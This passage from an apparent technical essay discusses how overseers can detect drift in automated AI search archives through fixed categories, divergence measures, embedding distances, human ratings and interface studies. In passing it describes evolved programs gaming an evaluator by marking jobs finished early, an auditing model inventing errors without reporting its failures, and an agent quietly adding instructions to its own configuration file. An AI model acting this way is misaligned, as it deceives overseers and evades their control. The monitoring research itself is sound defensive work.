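A residual category, such as "Other Topics" in Pal and Mueller's charts, can keep a steady share while its contents change. In the imaginary archive of 400 tasks, "Other" might contain 30 unrelated curiosities in one report and 30 persuasion tasks in the next, and its share would be 7.5% in both.

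No published study appears to have shown a summary hiding drift in a real archive, so this explanation is inferred from how such categories work. Every report could include the simplest safeguard, a comparison of the category's old entries with its new ones.

For a large residual category, an auditor could borrow a method from *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, which used the local outlier factor (LOF) to find unusual opinions. In outline,

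LOF of an entry = average density around its k nearest neighbours ÷ density around the entry itself,

where density is high if the nearest entries are close. A LOF of 1 means that the entry is in as crowded a region as its neighbours. A LOF of 2 means that the neighbours' surroundings are twice as dense on average. The researchers set k to 20 and selected the tenth of the opinions with the highest LOF in each group.

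LOF is better at finding the start of a new direction than at tracking its growth. If ten programs use the trick, each has at most nine similar programs among its 20 nearest neighbours, so its score can be high. Once there are 80, all 20 neighbours may use the trick, and the score falls back towards 1. An auditor should keep a list of the entries flagged in earlier reports and check how many similar ones have appeared since.

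Statistical rarity can also differ from what people consider unusual. The opinions with the highest local outlier factor (LOF) and those whose writers thought they were in the minority had a Jaccard similarity below 0.1.

### One model in several roles

In the main run of Automated Capability Discovery, GPT-4o filled every role, from inventing the tasks to writing the report. The choice of proposer affects which topics fill the archive, and using the same model as judge and summarizer adds another risk. A model that misclassifies the scheduling trick as a legitimate optimisation might propose it, accept it as new and describe it in the report as "faster completion". Agreement between the three stages would then be weak evidence that the description was right.

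Different models often make the same mistakes too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more errors in common, even if they came from different companies. When one model graded the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues connect this with earlier work on self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output.

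Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as judges that pick the better of two answers. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their combined evidence is worth roughly as much as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the formula, the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges.

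The correlation makes a second judge much less useful. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.64% of cases. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong in about 4.8% of cases, so when the first judge is wrong, the second is wrong too about 60% of the time.

Choosing a different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster, and found that the two types' errors were also correlated. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model.

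None of these studies tested novelty judges or archive summaries, so the claim that shared errors hide drift there is an inference. They do show that a second model from another company is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Hossain and colleagues raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8 by adding five small open-weight models to six frontier models. But the majority vote of all eleven models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies.

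Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. In a search archive, these could be entries that people have checked by hand. When the entries are programs, an auditor can also check them without relying on a model's opinion, by running them on a second evaluator that confirms whether each job was done and looking for programs whose scores drop sharply.

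### Rolling summaries

A search that runs for months may produce a regular report. To save time, the model might write each one from the previous report and the entries added since. Information that one report omits is then missing from the input to the next. *ConCise* (2026), which proposes an alternative for systems that answer questions in several steps, states this formally. If Z is a fact from round k and σ is the running summary, the sequence

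Z → σₖ → σₖ₊₁ → … → σₜ

can lose information about Z at every arrow but can't regain it, unless the system comes across the same fact again.

Small losses add up over repeated rewrites. If each rewrite has a 90% chance of keeping a minor remark, the remark has only a 35% chance of surviving ten. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, shows mathematically that repeated random copying can remove rare material even without any preference against it. Suppose 5% of the examples in a report concern the scheduling trick, and each new report draws its examples at random, with repeats allowed, from those in the last. The expected share stays at 5%, but the actual share varies until it reaches 0% or 100%, where it stays. For the average to remain 5%, the scheduling trick must disappear in 95% of cases.

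The mathematics describes simple statistical models of text, whereas a real archive keeps supplying new entries. If the trick is spreading, it can therefore reappear in the report after dropping out. The earlier figure of ten programs probably won't reappear, and the reader needs it to see that the number has grown.

A rolling report can also hide slow growth when it compares the archive only with the previous report. If the number of programs using the trick rises from 10 to 80 over 14 updates, the average increase per update is five programs, or 2.5% of the cluster. It would be reasonable to write in every report that little has changed since the last one.

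Experiments with other texts show that this loss also occurs when people, rather than language models, write the summaries. In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019), people summarised texts in a chain, each working from the previous summary. Their summaries kept fewer key phrases than those in a control group, and less important details often became more prominent.

In *Scaling Multi-Document Event Summarization*, Pratapa and Mitamura (2025) used open models from 2024 to compare several ways of summarising collections of about 100 documents. One method updated a running summary after each document, and another summarised each document and merged the results in stages. With both, the best intermediate summary contained clearly more of the important facts than the final one. In the running summaries, minor details from later documents displaced important facts found earlier.

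One of the two researchers also compared the summaries of 62 collections without knowing which method had produced each one. More than one summary could count as best or worst.

| Method | Rated best | Rated worst |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting relevant documents first | 45 | 4 |
| Reading all documents at once | 28 | 10 |
| Running summary | 18 | 21 |
| Merging in stages | 13 | 44 |

The loss can also be sudden. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes an AI agent that kept notes on how to carry out everyday tasks with apps and rewrote them after each task. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved without notes. This is one case, but a reader could easily mistake such a collapse for a tidy new summary.

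To prevent drift, Zhang and colleagues store notes as separate numbered items. A model proposes additions, and ordinary software merges them into the list, so the model never rewrites the whole list. *ConCise* also adds new conclusions to a list without compressing the old ones. An archive report could do the same by dating each finding and leaving it in place. But the list would keep growing, and software that removes near-duplicates could still delete a rare finding that resembles a common one.

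A summary can preserve some information through any number of updates. *MaxIM* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, if each update loses at most ε of the information relevant to a question, t updates lose at most t × ε in total. It also proves that none of this information need be lost if the answer can be computed from its previous value and the new evidence, and the summary has room to store it exactly. A running count meets these conditions, so software can keep an exact monthly tally of programs that fail the second evaluator, however often a model rewrites the text around it.

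### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have planted drift in a search archive and tested whether people noticed it from the summaries. The closest is probably *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, 2026), a small study that planted errors in documents and asked a language model to find them. The model found 50% of the errors in single documents and 60% in small batches, a difference that could be due to chance. In large batches it found 2.8%. It also invented errors in the style of the planted ones, including a "telepathic squirrel", and did not report that it had failed to process everything.

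Parekh and colleagues recommend using small batches and automatically checking every finding against the source text. Their study had no human readers, and the planted errors did not grow over time, so it does not show how well people would detect drift.

A direct test would start with a series of snapshots from a real archive. The experimenters would add a growing share of off-theme entries to some copies of the series and leave others unchanged. One group of readers would get summaries of the snapshots, and another would spend the same time reading random entries. Both groups would say whether the search had changed direction. The unchanged copies would show how often each group raised a false alarm.

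### When a summary exposes drift

In such a test, the readers of the summaries might well do better, because some changes are hard to see in individual entries. If one scheduling program marks jobs as finished a little early, that may look like an ordinary bug. The pattern is much harder to dismiss if a report shows that 80 programs contain the same line, up from ten a month ago.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) clustered changes in a language model's behaviour with the training examples most closely related to them, which helped reveal a fault in the training data. One cluster linked the model's new willingness to answer harmful requests to examples that marked the harmful answer as better than the refusal. The clustering also showed harmless habits, such as putting titles in bold. Someone reading the training examples one by one could have found a few wrong labels without realising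 how those labels had changed the model.

Summaries also let people search collections that nobody could read in full. *Watch the Weights* passed a million transcripts through several models, had GPT-5.1 describe the most extreme ones, and searched the descriptions for keywords. Short descriptions like these would omit a minority of programs, but they let a person scan a huge collection for patterns.

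The closest example of a summary that shows change over time comes from Diaz-Rodriguez, who applied k-LLMmeans to questions posted on an AI forum in 2021, divided into three successive batches. The summary of one cluster began with how to make image-recognition models more robust, moved on to how to implement them, and ended with practical problems such as unbalanced data. A reader can follow this change in three sentences without opening any of the posts.

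The example still needs to be checked against the posts. Diaz-Rodriguez highlighted the main points by hand and did not test whether the summaries of three random batches would have differed just as much. Counting how many posts in each batch mention robustness or unbalanced data would show whether the questions had changed or only the model's wording.

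## Measuring drift against a fixed reference

To look for a change of direction without relying on a summary, an auditor can compare later entries with a fixed reference, which is a set of categories, embeddings or human examples chosen before the run. The comparison produces a number that can't be reworded the way a summary can, although people still have to interpret it.

### Categories fixed before the run

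Before the search starts, the overseers list the kinds of entry they expect, with a short definition and a few examples of each, and add a category called "fits none". Software or people then sort the entries from each period into these categories, and the definitions stay the same throughout the run. Pal and Mueller instead took their themes from the finished papers, so their chart could not show how far those papers had moved from what anyone had expected beforehand.

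The "fits none" category has to be explicit. Otherwise a model that must choose between arithmetic and coding will put a persuasion task in one of them, and the counts will look normal. Each window should contain the same number of entries and, if possible, come from the full log, because an archive is missing the early entries that were later removed.

Suppose the overseers of the imaginary archive asked for tests of mathematics and programming. The 400 tasks might divide as follows, with persuasion tasks in the "fits none" column.

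| Tasks | Arithmetic | Coding | Fits none | Divergence from the first window (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 65 | 34 | 1 | 0 |
| 101–200 | 67 | 31 | 2 | 0.002 |
| 201–300 | 63 | 30 | 7 | 0.019 |
| 301–400 | 45 | 25 | 30 | 0.141 |

If a language model does the sorting, the auditor should keep its version and prompt fixed too. If either has to change, the model should sort the early windows again. Otherwise, a change in the sorter could look like a change in the search.

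### Jensen–Shannon divergence

The last column shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two sets of shares are. It uses entropy, a measure of how hard it is to guess the category of a randomly chosen entry:

H(P) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of category i. If P and Q are the shares in two windows, and M is their average, then

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q).

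Suppose an entry is drawn at random from one of two windows. The divergence is the average amount of information that the entry's category provides about which window it came from. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 bits when the windows have identical shares and 1 bit when they have no category in common. *LDA2Net* (2021), a study of topics in COVID-19 research, also gives a version that compares more than two distributions.

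For a category that rises from 5% to 40%, as the scheduling trick did, the steps are:

1. Average the shares. The category has (0.05 + 0.40) ÷ 2 = 0.225, and everything else has 0.775.
2. Calculate the entropy of the first window: −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 = 0.216 + 0.070 = 0.286.
3. Do the same for the second window: −0.40 log₂ 0.40 − 0.60 log₂ 0.60 = 0.529 + 0.442 = 0.971.
4. Do the same for the average: −0.225 log₂ 0.225 − 0.775 log₂ 0.775 = 0.484 + 0.285 = 0.769.
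5. Subtract the mean of the two windows' entropies from the entropy of the average: 0.769 − (0.286 + 0.971) ÷ 2 = 0.14 bits.

Some studies report the square root of this figure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0.37 here. A report should state which of the two it uses.

The divergence is small when a category starts from a low share. A rise from 5% to 10% gives only 0.007 bits, although the category's share has doubled. Sorting errors shrink the divergence further. If the sorter recognised only half of the programs that use the scheduling trick, the trick's measured share would rise from 2.5% to 20%, and the divergence would be 0.06 bits instead of 0.14.

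Random variation has the opposite effect, because two samples from an unchanged search will rarely have exactly the same shares. *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023) derives this bias for word frequencies and shows that it depends on the sample size and the size of the vocabulary. For two windows of n entries sorted into K categories, the average divergence without any real change is roughly

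(K − 1) ÷ 2.8n bits.

With three categories and 100 entries per window, chance alone would produce 0.007 bits on average, and more than about 0.022 bits one time in twenty. The third window in the table, at 0.019 bits, is not clearly different from the first, but the fourth is. With 20 categories, the average from chance alone would be about 0.07 bits, so a longer list of categories needs larger windows. The formula is unreliable when some categories are nearly empty. A safer test shuffles the dates of the entries many times and counts how often the shuffled windows differ as much as the real ones.

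Windows of different sizes also have different amounts of random variation. *Gender and the influence of research environment in topic selection* (2024) avoids this problem by comparing ten randomly chosen abstracts by each researcher with ten from the researcher's future department.

The same formula can measure how varied a collection is. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) averages the Jensen–Shannon distance between the word frequencies of two papers over 10,000 random pairs from each year, which brings the standard error below 0.001. This average shows whether papers are becoming more alike, but not whether their subjects have changed. If persuasion tasks replaced all the arithmetic tasks in an archive and were equally varied, the average could stay the same.

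### Distance from a seed set

Overseers can't always list categories in advance, especially for free-form ideas or images. They can instead choose a seed set of entries they consider typical, turn them into embeddings, and keep both the embeddings and the embedding model. A common measure of drift is

drift at time t = 1 − cos(cₜ, c₀),

where c₀ is the average embedding of the seed set and cₜ is the average for the current window. This is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so a drift of 0 means that the average direction has not changed.

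An average can hide large changes in individual entries. Suppose all the seeds point in one direction, and 10% of the entries in a later window point in an unrelated one. The drift is only 0.006. If half the entries have turned 60 degrees one way and half 60 degrees the other way, the drift is 0, although no entry resembles the seeds as closely as before. An auditor should therefore also measure each entry's distance from its nearest seed and report how many entries exceed a limit set in advance. In the first example, this would flag the full 10%.

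*A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) measures drift from the starting average in this way for eight language models over successive generations. Drift grew from 0.011 in the first generation to 0.053 in the fifth when the models' shared pool contained 25% human text, and from 0.009 to 0.039 when it contained 50%. These figures have no natural scale, so the study uses the gap between two runs with different random seeds as a noise floor. It also checks whether the models kept moving in the same direction, using the cosine between their total drift at different generations. An auditor could use this check to distinguish a steady trend from variation with no consistent direction.

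The choice of space can reverse the result. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compares how human and language-model writing changes over time. In a space of sentence embeddings, which reflect meaning, human writing drifted more than model writing in most matched comparisons, and this held with a different embedding model. In a space based on word frequencies, human writing drifted more in only 22–26% of comparisons. Someone who tried both spaces after the run could pick the more convenient answer, so the overseers should commit beforehand to using one space or reporting both.

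### Asking people whether the entries are relevant

An auditor cannot tell from either number whether a change is good. A rise from 5% to 40% gives 0.14 bits whether the new programs cheat or use a better scheduling method, and a fall from 40% to 5% gives the same figure. The seed-set distance measures how far entries have moved from the examples, but not whether the overseers would have welcomed them.

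People can fill this gap by rating a random sample of entries from each window. For each entry, they should say whether it is the kind of thing the search is meant to find and whether they understand it well enough to judge. These questions match the two parts of the definition of drift. Raters should see the entries in random order and without dates, so that they don't expect the later ones to be worse. Their standards may also change over the months, so each session should include some entries they have rated before.

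Suppose raters find 48 of 50 early entries relevant, but only 35 of 50 late ones. The share has fallen by 26 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 40. This estimate is precise enough to justify an investigation, and it takes only 100 readings.

| | Relevance stays high | Relevance falls |
|---|---|---|
| Small distance from the reference | The search is probably on course | People can see a change that the categories or embeddings miss |
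| Large distance from the reference | The search has probably found something new and useful | The search has probably drifted |

The top right cell is the main reason to rate entries even when the automatic measures look stable. A growing share of "no" answers to the second question is a warning in itself, however relevant the remaining entries seem.

### Replacing the people who bred pictures

A recent experiment shows how automatic measures can improve while an archive gets worse in ways people notice at once. On the website Picbreeder, a small neural network produced each picture by turning the coordinates of every point into a colour. A visitor chose one or more favourites from a set, and the software mutated or combined the networks behind those pictures to make the next set. Visitors could publish a picture for others to breed from.

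*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Picbreeder that replaces the human visitors with vision-language models, which can process images as well as text. It compares this version with an archive of 9,758 human-bred images published between 2008 and about 2016, which includes each image's ancestry.

In each session, a model sees 100 archived images, including highly rated, recent and random ones, and chooses one to breed from or starts from scratch. It picks parents from sets of 15 images for 20 generations, then publishes one image with a title. Other instances of the model rate the published images from 1 to 5. Most experiments used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each condition had six runs of 2,000 sessions.

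They measured four properties of the archives:

- Semantic recall is how well an archive depicts 1,824 common objects. For each noun, software finds the image with the closest embedding.
- Visual coverage is how spread out the images are. Software selects 100 images that are far apart in the embedding space, then draws a sphere of the same size around each. The score is the smallest radius at which the spheres contain every image.
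- Semantic coverage uses the same calculation on text. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a one-sentence caption for each image, and software embeds the captions.
- Tree balance is the J1 index of the archive's family tree.

They also tried replacing some of the model's choices with random ones, changing how many earlier steps of the session the model could see, and giving the model different personalities. For the personalities, another model wrote up to 1,000 short traits, such as a search for the yellow of a lemon rind, and the system added one at random to the instructions for each session.

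| Condition | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default: no random choices, one earlier step, no personalities | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| 5% random choices | 0.086 | 0.619 | 0.702 | 0.246 |
| 25% random choices | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| 50% random choices | 0.085 | 0.633 | 0.709 | 0.260 |
| 75% random choices | 0.084 | 0.639 | 0.706 | 0.303 |
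| 100% random choices within sessions | 0.082 | 0.610 | 0.700 | 0.275 |
| No earlier steps | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| 2 earlier steps | 0.083 | 0.583 | 0.675 | 0.339 |
| 10 earlier steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| 20 earlier steps | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
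| Everything random | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Human archive | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |

A moderate amount of randomness made the archives more varied but the images less sharp. With no memory of earlier steps, the models often published duplicates. With a memory of ten steps, several runs filled up with nearly identical soda cans seen from above. The 20-step condition is harder to interpret because it also required the model to explain how each published image was new.

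With 1,000 personalities, semantic coverage rose from 0.696 to 0.734, slightly above the human archive's 0.730, and semantic recall did not fall. Personalities seemed to be the most successful change by these measures, but when Earle and colleagues looked at the images, they found that 10–20% of the resulting archives consisted of noisy, mostly grey patterns that nobody could interpret. The other conditions produced almost no such patterns.

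The models' instructions were to evolve images resembling familiar real-world objects. The spread of these patterns was drift by that standard, yet every score in the table was at least as good as in the default condition.

### What caption-based metrics reward

The captions are the most likely explanation. A clear picture of a car will get much the same caption every time. A noisy pattern might be "a swirling galaxy" in one caption and "cracked desert soil" in another, so a few hundred similar patterns can produce captions about very different subjects. Semantic coverage measures how varied the captions are, and someone who read only the score would assume the pictures were equally varied.

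Each archive had 2,000 images, so 10–20% is 200 to 400 noisy images. If their captions were all different, 100 small spheres could not cover them, and the radius would have to grow. But if a new direction produced very similar entries, such as soda cans, one sphere could cover hundreds of them, and the archive could fill up with them without any rise in coverage.

Earle and colleagues suspect that some of the patterns work like adversarial images, which lead a model to report something that people don't see. Different personalities may have shaped the same pattern to suit conflicting preferences. The researchers have not tested this, but they suggest captioning each image several times and measuring how much the captions vary. An auditor could use the same check to exclude images with unstable captions before calculating coverage. The check would miss an image that the model misreads the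 same way every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro both chose the images and wrote the captions, so it could plausibly make the same mistake in both steps.

Semantic recall missed the problem for a different reason. It uses only the best image for each noun, so hundreds of illegible images don't lower the score as long as the good ones remain.

The fully random condition has a tree balance of 0.540, higher than the human archive and every condition with a model, because choosing parents at random spreads descendants evenly. High tree balance therefore isn't evidence of creative exploration. Random choice also nearly matched the default model on both kinds of coverage, and clearly beat the models given zero, two or ten earlier steps. These coverage figures don't support Earle and colleagues' description of random choice as a lower bound on everything except tree balance.

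The human archive is a useful reference, but another archive can match its scores without resembling it, because two archives can be equally spread out and have no subject in common. Researchers could compare them directly by measuring the distance from each model-bred image to the nearest human-bred one, then asking people to rate the images that were furthest away. Earle and colleagues recommend studies with human judges to calibrate their metrics.

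### Traits that nobody selects

An archive can also drift in ways that its quality score does not measure. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) built tiny language models that reproduce. Each one writes a "genome", a program that trains its offspring to write the genome in turn. Errors in the writing become mutations. At each step, Hintze tested several offspring and continued with the fittest.

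Hintze followed three separate lineages, each with different extra content in its genome.

| Content | What selection rewarded | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A controller that catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones | Score on the block task | The score rose from 0.475 to a perfect 1 in 107 steps |
| A short story that the program copies but never uses | Accurate and cheap copying | Copying became over 20,000 times cheaper, while the story drifted |
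| 100 facts in question-and-answer form | Accurate and cheap copying | No improvement in copying, and 26 of the facts mutated in 300 steps |

The story was an abridged version of *Moxon's Master* by Ambrose Bierce. Hintze compared its sentence embedding with that of the original text, which served as a frozen reference. After 300 steps, the cosine distance was 0.25. The story had lost its title and parts of words, and two deletions had shortened it from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes.

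The fitness score did not reflect this. It rose enormously in the same lineage because the models became so much easier to copy. A program search could likewise improve its scores for weeks while readable comments or safety checks gradually disappear from the code, unless the evaluation rewards keeping them. Overseers should therefore include such unscored features in the frozen reference.

The story was still under some selection, because a shorter genome takes less effort to copy. Some of the distance probably comes from losing 40% of the text rather than from changes in what remained. The experiment had only one lineage for each kind of content, so it can't show how fast such drift usually is. But the pattern also appeared in the block-catching lineage, where the effort of copying didn't count and a mutation doubled it.

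### Novelty over three generations of ideas

*EvoGens* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed references to track a search for research ideas. The system starts from a published paper and some of the works it cites. In each generation, GPT-4o-mini rewrites the current ideas using newly retrieved literature and combines pairs of dissimilar ideas. Another model scores the results, and the best idea from each cluster goes into the next generation.

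An idea counts as novel if its cosine similarity to each of its reference papers is below 0.4. It counts as diverse if its similarity to every other generated idea is below 0.8. The table shows the share of ideas that pass each test.

| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Diversity | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The ideas became less like one another, but the share of ideas far from the reference papers hardly changed. Li and colleagues suggest that later generations mainly recombine existing concepts. Their explanation is plausible, but they give no error margins, and a difference of two to four percentage points could be chance. A single score that mixed novelty with diversity would hide both trends.

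Because the reference papers stay the same, the novelty figures can be compared between generations, unlike the keyword scores that Pal and Mueller used for AI-written papers. However, with a fixed cut-off, an idea with a similarity of 0.39 and one with a similarity of 0.05 both count as novel, so ideas that have already passed the test could move much further from the reference papers without changing the score. An auditor should therefore plot the whole range of similarities for each generation.

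The study can't show whether the novel ideas were good, because a language model judged their quality and, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, no human experts evaluated them. Since the search also uses embeddings to pair dissimilar ideas, an auditor should measure drift with an embedding model that the search doesn't use.

### When the reference goes out of date

A frozen reference will eventually raise false alarms in a search that works as intended. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness in a way that makes this unavoidable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error that an observer makes in predicting entry T after seeing only the first t entries. A system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

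- Novelty: for any fixed t and any later entry T, there is an even later entry T′ with a higher expected error, so ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T) on average.
- Learnability: seeing more of the history reduces the expected error, so ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) on average whenever t < t′ < T.

An observer who stopped learning at time t is much like a frozen reference. If the first condition holds, the archive will keep gaining entries that the reference fits worse than earlier ones. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players with moves professionals would rarely have considered. A monitor based on professional games would have flagged some of its best moves, which human players later studied to improve their own play.

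One of the best-known kinds of discovery by Picbreeder's human users was a picture that turned into something entirely different, such as a car descended from a face, an eye and a frog. A model-bred car took smaller steps, through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament. An auditor measuring distance from the first ancestor would have found the human lineage more suspicious, although Earle and colleagues regard such bold steps as a strength.

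The second condition helps to separate discovery from noise. Hughes and colleagues imagine two televisions, neither of which is open-ended. One shows random static, and an observer soon learns what static looks like and then sees nothing new. Someone keeps switching the other to arbitrary new channels. Each channel is a surprise, but the earlier ones don't help the observer to predict the next.

An auditor could adapt this into a test by training one predictor on tasks 1–100 and another on tasks 201–300, then comparing how well they predict tasks 301–400. Both are trained on the same number of tasks. If the predictor trained on later tasks does much better, the recent tasks have a pattern that can be learned. If both do badly, the search may be producing noise. Judging whether the change is welcome still requires human ratings, since a trick for cheating an evaluator is also easy to learn.

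Old approvals can also become outdated. In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) note that an entry may be acceptably safe by the standards of an observer at time t, while a later, more novel entry is not. They conclude that overseers of open-ended systems have to keep updating their guidance. They also cite a report about OpenClaw, an AI agent that set up a nightly job to add instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. A daily comparison with a frozen copy of the file would have revealed the first addition within a day.

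If the overseers update the reference by adding every new kind of entry to the list of expected ones, the measured drift will always be small. It is safer to update only after people have read a sample of the "fits none" entries and decided which kinds they want. They can then divide "fits none" into approved, unwanted and undecided kinds without changing the original categories. The old counts remain valid, and software can sort the entries from every earlier window into the new subdivisions. The auditor should keep reporting the distance from the original reference alongside the distance from the latest one, with the date of each update and the name of the person who approved it.

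## What people understand when they use these tools

People can come away from a clear map or an accurate report with the wrong idea of an archive. Few developers have tested for this. Domain experts have not formally evaluated Pal and Mueller's charts, for example. Liang and colleagues went further with EvoMaestro, their tool for watching and steering program evolution. They interviewed eight experts before building it, had one expert use it for a week, and then compared it with an existing interface in a study with 12 people.

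### What the experts asked for

The existing interface was ShinkaEvolve's web dashboard, which shows the programs of a finished run as a family tree and their scores, code changes and logs in tabbed panels. As the first section described, the experts found it hard to see the ideas behind the programs or the direction of the whole search.

The dashboard contained descriptions of the idea behind each edit, but most people overlooked them. Two people who found the descriptions said they were the most helpful information on the screen. People could compare a program only with its parent, so one experienced user wrote down scores by hand.

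Four experts suggested dimming low-scoring programs, while two wanted a measure of novelty to make unusual ones stand out. The novelty measure is more useful for an audit, because a filter based on scores hides abandoned attempts and may hide the weak first version of something new.

### From the whole tree down to the code

EvoMaestro opens with its radial family tree, in which each sector is an island and colour shows the score. Gold circles mark the best program on each island. Light bulbs mark programs that deserve a closer look, by default those that score at least 15% higher than their parent. A sudden exploit of the evaluator would probably get a light bulb, but a trick that spread through many small gains would not. Users can base the light bulbs on something else, such as how much a program differs from others.

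An overview next to the tree, written by a language model, summarizes which strategies the search has explored, which look promising and which failed. A separate scatter plot groups programs by the reasoning the model gave for its edits. Users can switch to embeddings of the code to compare the two groupings.

Clicking a program highlights its line of descent and opens its scores and description, and from there the user can go to the code. A chat assistant explains a program or compares two. It can also attach its comments to particular lines of code, which makes its explanations easier to check.

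Users can also suggest an edit, merge two programs, ban a program from producing more offspring, or pause the run. An auditor would need a record of these decisions, because after a few of them the archive reflects the user's preferences as well as the search's rules.

### A week with one user

The week-long demonstration of EvoMaestro shows how a summary can lead to a useful check. The user, a doctoral student in theoretical computer science and a co-author of the paper, spent about 16 hours using it to evolve programs that route traffic through a large computing cluster.

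After 92 programs, the overview listed two successful strategies and showed that earlier search loops with a time limit had mostly failed. This made him wonder whether the best programs were using the 50 seconds they were allowed. He opened several and found that the longest run took 20 seconds. He then told the model to keep searching until just before the limit, and the best score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500. By the end, the run had produced over 200 programs and a best score of 45,800.

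The overview was useful because the co-author who used it checked its implications against the recorded running times. Someone relying on the overview alone might have concluded that time-limited search would not work, although a version of it later did. Liang and colleagues present the week only as an illustration, because their co-author was unusually motivated and had helped shape the tool.

### What the ratings measure

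In the user study, 12 people tried both interfaces, with a different optimisation problem and a run of about 50 programs for each interface. Half started with EvoMaestro and half with ShinkaEvolve. They had 25 minutes with each interface, then rated it on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating | EvoMaestro | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability, mean of five questions | 6.20 | 4.65 |
| Usability, mean of three questions | 6.31 | 4.61 |
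| Overall workload, median (lower is better) | 3.08 | 4.25 |
| Frustration, median (lower is better) | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Own success at the tasks, median (lower is better) | 3.0 | 3.0 |

These numbers are participants' ratings of the interfaces and of their own work. For understandability, participants rated how far they agreed with statements such as "The system allows me to clearly see the algorithm used by each node." Someone who had misunderstood the algorithm could agree just as strongly as someone who had understood it. The workload score comes from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about demands such as time pressure and effort. Participants found EvoMaestro much less demanding, but did not think they had done the tasks any better with it.

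Participants in the EvoMaestro study had to describe the main strategies in the run and identify any programs that exploited weaknesses in the evaluator, which is very close to an auditor's job. These questions had right and wrong answers, but Liang and colleagues report no scores for them, so the study can't show whether EvoMaestro helped anyone find an exploit.

The preference for EvoMaestro is probably real, since it had higher ratings on all eight questions that covered both interfaces. The evidence for each question is weaker, because only one of the differences is significant when the usual 5% threshold is divided by eight to allow for eight tests. Three participants had also taken part in the interviews. Only EvoMaestro let people steer a live run, but the two interfaces differ in so many other ways that the study can't show which feature made the difference.

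People rated the chat assistant higher than any other single feature, with a mean of 6.42 when asked whether it had helped them understand programs they would have found hard to grasp on their own. They were also least able to check the explanations of those programs. Liang and colleagues warn that generated explanations may be plausible but incorrect, and that experts may miss the errors, especially outside their own field. They recommend showing more clearly what explanations are based on and checking explanations with other models.

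Some participants said that being able to intervene made the results easier to trust. Intervening shows that the search responds to instructions, but it doesn't test the overview or the chat. Liang and colleagues caution that runs of 50 and 200 programs don't establish that the interface would work with thousands.

### Galleries of cars

*From Metrics to Meaning*, by Walton, Evans and colleagues, also provides some evidence on how people use MAP-Elites archives. It studies the Genetic Car Designer, an online tool in which a person and an evolutionary algorithm design a simple two-dimensional car to travel as far as possible in 30 seconds. Users can build cars in an editor, or open four galleries of earlier designs and pass the ones they like back to the algorithm. Three galleries are MAP-Elites archives with 12 cells each, based on wheel speed, wheel size and body shape. The fourth, a control,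 shows designs picked at random from everything tested so far.

The field study covered 808 sessions, some of which may have come from the same person. In half of them, people only watched. Among the rest, sessions in which somebody opened a gallery lasted 23 minutes on average, compared with nine minutes for sessions in which nobody did. The best car also improved more in the gallery sessions, by an average of 373% over the best starting design, compared with 197% in the others.

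The galleries may not have caused either difference. Users chose whether to open one, and the keener ones probably did so more often. Longer sessions also gave the algorithm more time to improve the cars. When Walton and colleagues repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 12 engineering students and a fixed number of generations, they found no significant link between using galleries and the quality of the final car.

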